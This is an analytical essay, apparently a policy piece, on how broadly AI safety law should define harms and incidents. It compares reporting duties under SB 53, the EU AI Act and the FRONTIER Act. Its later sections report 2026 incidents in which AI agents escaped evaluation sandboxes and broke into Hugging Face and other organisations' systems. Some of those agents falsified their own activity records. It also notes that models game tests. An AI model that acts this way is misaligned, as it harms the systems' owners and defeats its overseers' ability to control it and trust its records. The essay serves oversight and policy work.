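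Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals get into people's homes through smart devices, surveillance makes citizens afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and no one can restore order because people trust their governments too little. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

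The final shock in this story is the kind of event that narrow laws try to prevent, so a minimal core that worked might have prevented this collapse. But Kasirzadeh's point is about how weak the society had become before the attack, and a banking crisis or a drought might have brought it down instead.

The story is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and most of its support comes from analogies. Greenhouse gases build up from individually trivial emissions, one power station's failure can spread through a grid, and COVID-19 disrupted economies far from where it started. These cases show that small causes can accumulate and spread in connected systems, but not that deepfakes, job losses and surveillance will combine as Kasirzadeh describes. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the idea.

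Even if the idea is right, it is hard to turn into a legal duty. Suppose that trust in elections declines over ten years, partly because of millions of outputs from dozens of models and partly because of politicians and newspapers. No single developer caused the decline or could have prevented it. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that the effects are too complex to track, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a fair answer for a researcher, but a regulator who knows that trust is falling still doesn't know whom to fine.

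Under pollution law, a regulator can limit what each factory emits without proving which factory caused which child's asthma, because the duty covers the factory's emissions, not the final harm. The same approach could work for AI wherever someone can measure a system's contribution to a harm. An inspector can count how often an image model fulfills requests to undress people in photographs, or compare how often a hiring tool rejects men and women. But there is no similar way to measure how much one chatbot has reduced trust in elections.

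A more modest change would be to drop the words "in a single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk, as the draft Great American AI Act did. But this would still not cover Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which harms of different kinds come from different companies' systems.

Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Most of the network's work belongs to governments. They would need information from developers, such as what people use the models for and what goes wrong, so the accumulation argument supports broad reporting duties more clearly than broad duties to prevent harm.

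### Who decides what counts as safety

Which harms "nearly everyone" wants to prevent depends on who was asked. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They wanted a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. For them, making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

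The choice of experts can matter even when everyone agrees that safety means keeping people alive. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of car engineers whose expertise was deep but narrow. They made wrong assumptions about women's bodies, and so designed cars that killed women at far higher rates than men. Developers and security officials could similarly agree on a list of AI disasters and overlook dangers that neither group is likely to face.

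Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks "safety for whom?" and recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave at the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked if that wasn't existential for her. Wang also points out that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and fail the Blueprint's test, or the reverse.

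Researchers have long used "safety" broadly. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) selected 383 papers from 2,783 found by searching academic databases and following citations from influential papers, then sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk excludes researchers, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures.

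The review is good evidence about the research field, with some limits. Its search ended in November 2023 and left out most work outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences, including the online forums where people often discuss existential risk. The search also looked for variations on "safe", "robust" and "align", so it would have missed a paper on biased lending that used none of those words. The review shows that much AI safety research is ordinary engineering, but it is weaker evidence on whether discrimination belongs in safety law.

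The worry about resistance applies only partly to the American laws. Their thresholds start at 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a legislator can vote for them without believing that AI might end humanity.

Some people who worry about extinction dislike the broad definition for a different reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, says in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) that preventing AI from killing everyone is a different problem from making bank loans fair, and that the two need different names. Nelson replies in the same article that the foundational work always defined safety broadly, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow it. The history of the term doesn't settle how broad the legal duties should be. Yudkowsky objects to the shared name, and a legislature could meet that objection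 by passing one law on extinction and another on lending.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests judging every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between them. A minimal core can pass that test, since the size of a harm and the difficulty of reversing it are legitimate reasons to prioritize preventing it. But its supporters have to explain why they exclude a particular harm. They can't exclude it just because people who work on AI safety have not traditionally studied it.

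The most serious reply to the definition argument is that other laws already cover the other concerns. Civil rights law forbids discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a machine makes the decision, and consumer law forbids fraud. On this view, frontier law is narrow because it fills a gap in existing law, which already protects job applicants from discrimination.

Murder, terrorism and computer hacking were already illegal when legislators passed the frontier laws, so an older prohibition doesn't by itself rule out a new duty. The case for a new duty depends on whether the older law gives someone who can prevent the harm enough reason to do so. Discrimination law gives an employer some reason to check its hiring tool, but that reason is weak if rejected applicants rarely suspect the tool. Existing law may well be enough for harms that victims notice at once and can easily prove.

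Public opinion might help decide whose concerns go on the list. In Albergotti's article, Nelson says that young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers by algorithms "all have some bipartisan support". UNICEF reports that in some of the countries it studied, as many as two in three children were worried about someone using AI to make fake sexual pictures or videos, although the proportion varied widely between countries.

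People can worry about a harm without wanting developers to have a legal duty to prevent it. A child who fears fake images might want the police to catch whoever makes them, or the app that produces them taken down. To learn how broad people think developers' duties should be, researchers would have to describe a harm, offer a choice of who should prevent it, and mention a drawback of prevention, such as a chatbot that refuses more requests. Asking only whether people are concerned will make almost any harm look like one the duties should cover.

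## Do added duties weaken the most important ones?

A legislator could agree that discrimination, manipulation and sexual deepfakes all deserve legal duties and still want to keep them out of a law on frontier AI. A developer has a limited number of safety staff, and if they have to assess bias, they have less time to work on biological weapons risks. If every new duty takes effort away from preventing catastrophes, adding duties could leave the public less safe. But some new duties could make catastrophes easier to prevent, for example by forcing a developer to build a monitoring system that helps with both kinds of harm.

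### A model of divided effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled workers who have several tasks. They discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, a bonus for one task encourages work on it but draws attention away from competing tasks. If nobody can measure performance on an important task, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

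A simple version with invented numbers shows how this could apply to a developer. The developer puts effort e1 into catastrophic risk and effort e2 into another duty, such as preventing discrimination. The law creates an incentive of b1 for each unit of e1 and b2 for each unit of e2, mostly by making neglect expensive. The effort costs the developer

½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number k lies between −1 and 1. Work on one task raises the cost of work on the other if k is positive and lowers it if k is negative.

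The developer adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as the incentive is worth:

- b1 = e1 + k·e2
- b2 = e2 + k·e1

If both efforts are positive, solving these equations gives e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²). The table keeps b1 at 1 and varies b2, the incentive for the other duty.

| How the tasks interact | Incentive for the other duty (b2) | Effort on catastrophic risk (e1) | Effort on the other duty (e2) |
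|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The formula doesn't apply to the top row, because it would make e2 negative. The developer instead ignores the other duty and sets e1 at 1. It would keep ignoring that duty until b2 rose above 0.5, so a weakly enforced duty would have no effect here.

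Whether an added duty weakens the most important one depends on whether the two tasks compete or help each other, which the sign of k represents. If they compete, a strong enough second duty can eliminate work on catastrophic risk. If they help each other, the same kind of duty raises that work from 1.33 to 2.

Even if the tasks compete, the legislature doesn't have to choose between them. With k at 0.5 and b2 at 1, it could raise b1 from 1 to 1.25. Effort on catastrophic risk would return to 1, and the developer would still put 0.5 into the other duty. A broad law with a stiffer penalty for neglecting catastrophic risk could protect the public from catastrophes as well as a narrow law does, but it would cost developers more.

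This argument is an analogy from employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and sales commissions, and admitted they were stretching it when they applied it more widely. Their evidence is also about how firms organise and pay people. For example, when individual sales were hard to measure, electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents. This evidence gives some support to the general logic, but nobody can use it to estimate k for AI developers.

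### When nobody can measure the effort

Raising b1 works only if a regulator can tell how much a developer is doing about catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore pass a test without making its model much safer.

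Higher stakes can also discourage a developer from finding problems. Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old version, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. The policy was voluntary, but a legal penalty could have the same effect if it depended on a developer's own test results. Independent testers would reduce the problem if they had enough access and the developer couldn't choose lenient ones.

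The model most strongly supports a minimal core if regulators can't measure work on catastrophic risk. In the teaching example, the only way to encourage the unmeasured skills is to weaken the reward for the measured ones. Similarly, if inspectors can easily check a hiring tool for bias but can hardly judge a developer's precautions against a pandemic, a strong duty on bias could draw effort away from those precautions, which matter more. A higher penalty for neglecting pandemic risk might not restore that effort.

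But a narrow law can also distort how developers divide their effort among the duties it contains. An inspector can check whether a developer published its framework on time much more easily than whether the framework reduced any risk, so the developer may put its effort into the document. A rule that singled out theft of model weights might pull security engineers away from routine work such as fixing known software flaws. Solving this problem requires better measurement, or fewer rewards for work that is easy to check, rather than a shorter list of harms.

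### Where the work competes and where it overlaps

Safety duties are most likely to compete for resources just before a release. Suppose a company has three weeks to test a new model, and the law requires tests for weapons assistance, cyberattacks, discrimination and manipulation. The tests need some of the same engineers and computers, and the same executives have to read the results. If the release date is fixed, adding a test probably leaves less time for the others. Similarly, an auditor with a fixed budget and twice as many duties to check will look at each less closely.

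New duties don't always compete with existing ones for the same specialists. A pathogen expert who tests models for weapons risks would be little use for finding bias in a hiring tool, and a discrimination lawyer couldn't do her job. A developer needs more money to hire the lawyer, but it can keep the pathogen expert. The largest developers can also hire and train more engineers if they know about a duty a year or two in advance, so a duty with a long lead time should disrupt existing safety work less than one that starts within a month.

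Some duties conflict in ways that more money can't fix. To catch someone who spreads a weapons project over many innocent-looking conversations, a developer may have to keep and compare those conversations, but a strict privacy duty could require it to delete them. Work on one goal would then undo work on the other, so k would be positive even for a company with unlimited staff.

Security, monitoring and incident reporting are better candidates for a negative k. Access controls that stop intruders from copying a model can also stop them from reading users' private conversations. A developer that already has software for detecting dangerous requests and staff for reviewing them can extend both to cover requests for sexual deepfakes at a lower cost than starting from nothing. A team that investigates small failures may learn why a safeguard failed before the same weakness contributes to a disaster.

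OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example of this overlap. The company had just dealt with an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, and had separate evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Both made better monitoring, alignment and containment during training more urgent. But both dangers belong to the control core, so the example supports adding loss of control to a law on misuse much more than it supports adding discrimination.

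Monitoring for a second harm might at first help prevent catastrophes, because it helps pay for the monitoring system, but it might get in the way later as false alarms accumulate. Each new category of forbidden content creates more of them, and reviewers who have to check thousands may miss the one serious case. A legislature could limit this problem by requiring developers to review alerts about the most dangerous content first.

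### What developers' frameworks show

Developers have already tried concentrating on a few risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has counted a capability as a relevant risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has a separate group of "Research Categories" for capabilities that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet these criteria, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its safeguards. Requiring measurability makes practical sense, but a grave danger can then get less formal attention because nobody has found a good way to test for it.

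OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denies that this excuses the company. The original framework had a threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act, which sounds severe enough. OpenAI's stated reason was severity, so it isn't evidence that persuasion had been taking staff away from work on weapons.

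The change did not end OpenAI's work on persuasion either. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Removing a harm from the main framework frees effort only to the extent that the company stops working on that harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and kept the older one as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A company can evidently keep a short internal list of risks while being subject to a longer legal one, though this requires more paperwork.

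Developers' safety frameworks suggest that a short list of risks isn't enough to produce thorough work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, yet the median score was 18%. The highest score was 34%, for Anthropic's framework. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't entirely due to an impossible standard.

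The companies with the shortest lists of risks did not do noticeably better. Google DeepMind was the only one whose framework covered all four risk areas the researchers looked for (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research), and it scored 20%. Cohere, which explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, came last with 8%. But twelve companies of very different sizes are too few to isolate the effect of a list's length, and a rich company can afford both a longer list and a better framework.

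The scores have other limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised in writing, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. They scored Anthropic's framework before its 2026 revision. They also work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve scored. Most importantly, they didn't observe any company before and after it took on another duty, which a direct test of crowding out would require.

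The differences within the frameworks are more informative. On security measures against the theft or escape of a model, the best company scored 74%, partly because it described its encryption standards and other controls in detail. On measures against loss of control, the median was 6%. Every company scored 10% or less on open-ended searches for unknown kinds of risk. The multitask model would predict this pattern if companies favoured work they could specify and check. The same pattern would also appear if computer security were simply an older science with established standards, and nobody yet knew how to keep a very capable model under control.

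Strengthening the weakest parts of company governance would help with almost any duty. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. If a broader law led a company to appoint a risk officer who could delay a launch, the officer could do so because of bioweapons test results as well as bias in the model. Other industries already use these practices, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for a scientific advance.

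Vague promises seem a more immediate problem than long lists of duties. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even about pausing development. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that has only said it may do something can hardly be in breach. In the model's terms, b1 is close to zero for such a promise, however few harms the law covers. Removing a duty on discrimination would then do little to reduce catastrophic risk, and a minimum standard for frameworks, as in the FRONTIER Act, could do much more.

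### Regulators with several goals

The agency that enforces the law also has to divide its effort. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the multitask model to American government agencies and argues that an agency will tend to neglect a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency's officials sincerely want what Congress wants and industry hasn't captured the agency. Congress can't observe the officials' sincerity, so it rewards the results it can see.

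The US Forest Service is his main case. Congress originally tasked it with protecting water sources and producing timber. A 1960 law added goals such as recreation, grazing and wildlife, and a 1976 law required the service to maintain the diversity of plants and animals and to protect soil and scenery. Yet the service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s, often causing substantial environmental harm. It was also slow to gather information about the spotted owl, a bird that depends on old forests. In a 1990 survey, even its own employees said it was heavily focused on timber.

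Wildlife is much harder to count than timber. One researcher estimated in the 1980s that tracking a single major bird species in one forest could cost over $1 million a year. But this difficulty is only one possible reason the service favoured timber. President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the money wanted more timber, and the service had been producing it for decades, so it might have favoured timber even if owls had been easy to count.

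In this history, the original goal did well and the added goals suffered, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of a minimal core fear. An AI safety office that began with catastrophes might behave the same way, especially if it recruited people who had accepted lower pay to help prevent a pandemic. Giving it a duty to address discrimination could then produce very little work on discrimination and leave its work on catastrophes almost unchanged.

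The FBI's history is closer to the feared result. Biber cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found that the bureau long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, to the detriment of drug distribution and other organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and work on organised crime carried a greater risk of scandal and corruption. An AI regulator that dealt with everyday harms could similarly report how many complaints it resolved each month, but it would have nothing to count if it helped prevent a pandemic. If Congress set the regulator's budget by the number of cases closed, officials would have a good reason to move staff to complaints.

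Neither case involved AI or a law that added duties for private companies, so both are only analogies. US workplace safety law would be a closer comparison, because it combines specific standards with a general duty on employers to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. Researchers could examine whether injuries covered by the specific standards rose in places where inspectors began to use the general duty more often. This would come much closer to measuring k than the forest and bank robbery cases do.

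Biber describes several remedies. Congress can make the important trade-offs itself, but it delegates to agencies because it lacks the time. Congress can also order an agency to develop better measures of a neglected goal, though officials may resist. Another agency can be allowed to comment on the first agency's decisions or given the power to block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has a version of this blocking power where federal projects threaten endangered species. The power to block decisions protects a neglected goal better than comments do, but it can lead to delay and expensive lawsuits.

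Congress can also give conflicting goals to separate agencies. Bengio and colleagues relied on a similar division of labour in 2026, when they narrowed the *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel was to look at broader concerns.

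Dividing the work is harder for regulators than for report writers, because regulators' orders can conflict. A catastrophe agency could tell a developer to keep its users' conversations for a year, while a privacy agency could tell it to delete them after a month. Separate agencies would each protect their own goal from neglect, but somebody would still have to decide how long the developer keeps the conversations.

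## Would the narrow definitions have caught the incidents of 2026?

A regulator can't act on a danger it doesn't know about, and often only the developer can report it. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers without their developers intending it, so we can now test the narrow definitions on real events. For each event, we can ask whether it involved a catastrophic risk, and whether the developer had to report it and to whom.

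### Four cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents got past the barriers that isolated them from the internet and from each other, and some falsified the records of their own activity. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

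OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company realised only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

A month earlier, OpenAI agents had gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

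The last case is older and involves a different kind of harm. The sixteen-year-old mentioned earlier died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. It helps to assume that the allegation is true when testing whether the definitions would cover such a death.

### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it applied to both companies when the break-ins happened. All the break-ins resemble one of the law's listed causes, a cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also evaded their developer's control, which is another listed cause. But none of the break-ins is known to have caused anything close to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

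The models may still have posed a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers foreseeable harm, whether or not it has happened. Agents that can break into a software company might also be able to break into a hospital network. A developer that learned of such an attack would have good reason to reconsider its risk assessment, and California could fine it for ignoring its own safety framework.

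The duty to report incidents depends much more on what has already happened. The loss-of-control clause requires that someone be injured, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. The known damage was also too small for the clause on catastrophic harm. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers might apply, because some of the agents had falsified their records. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it probably wouldn't apply here because OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

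The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI argues that a developer can't judge this with confidence. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have decided either way. If they had decided that the incident qualified, the company would have had 15 days from 20 July to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which made the deadline 4 August.

SB 53 also requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no public data shows whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold. LawAI expects that more efficient training will soon produce models that fall below the threshold but are more capable than today's frontier models, so it recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

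California might not learn much from a report. LawAI points out that the developer only has to describe briefly what happened and when, explain why the law covers the event, and say whether the model was in use inside the company. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

SB 53 probably didn't require a report on the Australian portal or Anthropic's three breaches, because there is no public evidence of an injury or of a model deceiving its developer. The law would not have covered the teenager's death even if it had been in force at the time. A death is serious enough for the loss-of-control clause, but the chatbot was talking to a customer, as OpenAI had designed it to do, and no one had lost control of it.

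### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Its definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
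- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but it still fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. LawAI finds that only harm to property is plausibly relevant. Hugging Face does not currently count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it, also considers how permanent the damage is, which makes it harder to count a break-in that engineers can repair.

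The definition fits poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a medical device that might injure a patient. After ChatGPT appeared, they added a section on general-purpose models but kept the old definition.

The European Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines under which "serious incidents" also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of their examples is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a model can be the attacker in such a breach as well as the target, so the guidelines arguably cover the Hugging Face incident. Under the Code of Practice, developers should similarly report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model was directly or indirectly involved. Neither document binds a court or specifies what makes a breach serious. LawAI considers the number of agents,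 their escape from isolation and their falsified records to be signs of seriousness.

The EU's definition also leaves open whether a report must cover a model that is not on the EU market. OpenAI's internal model might not have triggered the duty to report by itself, but GPT-5.6 Sol probably did. The report would then have needed to include the internal model, because a useful account could not leave out the model mainly responsible. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting.

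OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. But it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. The reporting duty already applied on all three occasions, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the gaps in reporting. OpenAI's report on the most notorious incident is weak evidence that the EU's definition works, because OpenAI also disclosed that incident publicly.

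The teenager's death fits the EU definition much better than any of the break-ins. If a chatbot contributed to a death in Europe today, it would plausibly be a serious incident, because the definition covers even a single death caused indirectly. The developer would have to report it only if there was enough evidence of the chatbot's role, and that role is hard to establish in a suicide. But the boy died in the United States, before the EU's duties on these models applied.

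### The FRONTIER Act of July

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the attack on Hugging Face most clearly, but it was not law. The bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it in July, would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. They would have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. For OpenAI, that period would have run from 20 July to 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement that Lori Trahan's office published.

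Unlike the EU's approach, the bill counts intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. But the attack on Hugging Face appears to have caused far less damage than that.

It is less clear whether the bill would cover Anthropic's breaches. In a misconfigured evaluation, a model may do exactly what its testers asked and attack a real organisation because the testers failed to seal off the environment. The bill does not define "loss of control", so this would count if the phrase refers to the developer's inability to contain the effects, but not if it refers to the model's disobedience. The teenager's death would not be reportable under the bill, for the same reason as in California.

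The table shows how each law would have applied if it had been in force everywhere and every model had exceeded the 10^26 threshold, so the results depend only on the definitions.

| Event | Listed cause of catastrophic risk? | Above 50 casualties or $1 billion? | SB 53: report to California's Office of Emergency Services? | EU: report to the AI Office? | FRONTIER Act: report to the Under Secretary of Commerce? |
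|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, autonomous cyberattack and evading control | No | Only if the falsified records showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, as loss of control |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably, autonomous cyberattack | No known harm on that scale | Probably not | Unclear | Probably, as loss of control |
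| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed July 2026 | Probably, autonomous cyberattack | No known harm on that scale | Probably not | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of loss of control |
| Teenager's suicide, April 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No |

SB 53 and the EU's duties on these models were in force at the time of all the break-ins but not at the time of the suicide. The FRONTIER Act was not in force at the time of any of the four incidents.

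### A short list and a high threshold

SB 53's short list of harms already included autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. The law probably didn't require a report of the Hugging Face attack because the damage was too small. Adding discrimination, manipulation or privacy to the list would not have changed this, so the attack does not show that a short list is inadequate. California could have made the attack reportable just by dropping the death-or-injury requirement from its loss-of-control clause, as the FRONTIER Act does.

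Even if California lowered every threshold to one death, its law would not cover the chatbot case, because a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot does not fall under weapons, cyberattacks or escape from control. Supporters of a minimal core can therefore fix the Hugging Face problem without giving up their list, but legislators would have to add a new kind of harm to cover the teenager's death.

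A law can also use different thresholds for different duties. It makes sense to require strong evidence of a very large danger before the government stops a company from using its model, because a mistaken order would be expensive. The threshold for reporting can be lower, because a mistaken report only wastes some staff time. The FRONTIER Act already works this way. It reserves emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks but requires reports of even harmless escapes.

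### Adding near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent finds a way out of its test environment but a second barrier stops it. An incident definition that requires injuries excludes near misses, although they may reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which applies only to high-risk systems, describes reporting as an early-warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. Requiring reports only after serious harm partly defeats that purpose.

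California is considering changes. An executive order, N-9-26, directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control of the kind seen at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes to make four kinds of event reportable even if they cause no harm:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of unreleased model weights;
- a model getting around its developer's controls;
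- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure.

LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and any other event they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. It prefers observable events where possible, because a developer can more easily tell whether a model attacked a server than whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have to report its three breaches without anyone having to decide whether the models were out of control.

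Representative Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November 2026, respond to the same problem. They add near misses to the reportable incidents and cover models that deceive their developers. The July bill already listed deception but, like California, only when it materially increased risk. Dropping that condition would make more difference than listing deception again. Trahan's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, promised the full text later, but it had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is too early to know how the bill will define a near miss. The revisions would also let stronger state laws survive, whereas the July version would have prevented California from adding new reporting duties.

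Developers can report only what they notice, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. If the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, the rule could reward companies for not looking. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For an escape like the one in July, such procedures might matter more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

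### Too many reports?

The main objection to wide reporting is that it could overwhelm the regulator. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month and get around a control in one of every 100,000. The developer would have 100 events to report each month, and ten such developers would have 1,000. Most might be trivial, such as an agent opening a file it was supposed to leave alone. An official who reads hundreds of these could easily miss a report of a real danger.

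The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse because it requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, though not every report from the public. The office that would review them doesn't exist yet. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the bill's shorter deadline. Another essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, doubts that the new office would work better than the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it describes as sidelined and short of resources and talent. There is also little experience to learn from, since only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

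One of LawAI's two proposals, a duty to report every instance of a model getting around its controls, is clear but could produce a huge number of reports. The other, a duty to report whatever the developer considers important, would produce fewer, but a developer that considered nothing important would report nothing. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring a prompt report when a model reaches an outside system or deceives its developer, and a monthly summary of smaller events. The prompt report would not have to be long. Taylor Wessing notes that the EU's rules for high-risk systems already let companies send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

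A duty to report can be much broader than a duty to prevent, because it requires far less of the developer. A company that reports a near miss doesn't have to show that it could have avoided it, and the regulator doesn't have to decide whether anyone was careless. Reporting could even have its own statute. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Nathaniel Moran's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce.

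The events of 2026 give this reply some support. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, entered the Australian portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had known about the first two incidents and reported them promptly, a regulator might have seen the pattern before the third, though it is less clear what the regulator could have done. In California, it could not have used SB 53 to compel the company to investigate, which is why LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to demand records and testimony and examine the systems involved.

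Developers will also report less if a report is likely to be used against them. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. LawAI suggests also protecting those who report from sanctions, as aviation does. Weil's proposal that courts impose punitive damages for near misses would discourage reporting, since a company facing a huge award for an event that harmed few people would have a strong reason to keep it quiet. A legislature could protect companies from fines for incidents they report promptly, penalise concealment, and leave victims free to sue. But Weil's awards would be far larger than ordinary compensation, so a developer might still decide that risking a fine for concealment was cheaper than reporting.

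## Which harms should developers answer for, and which deployers and users?

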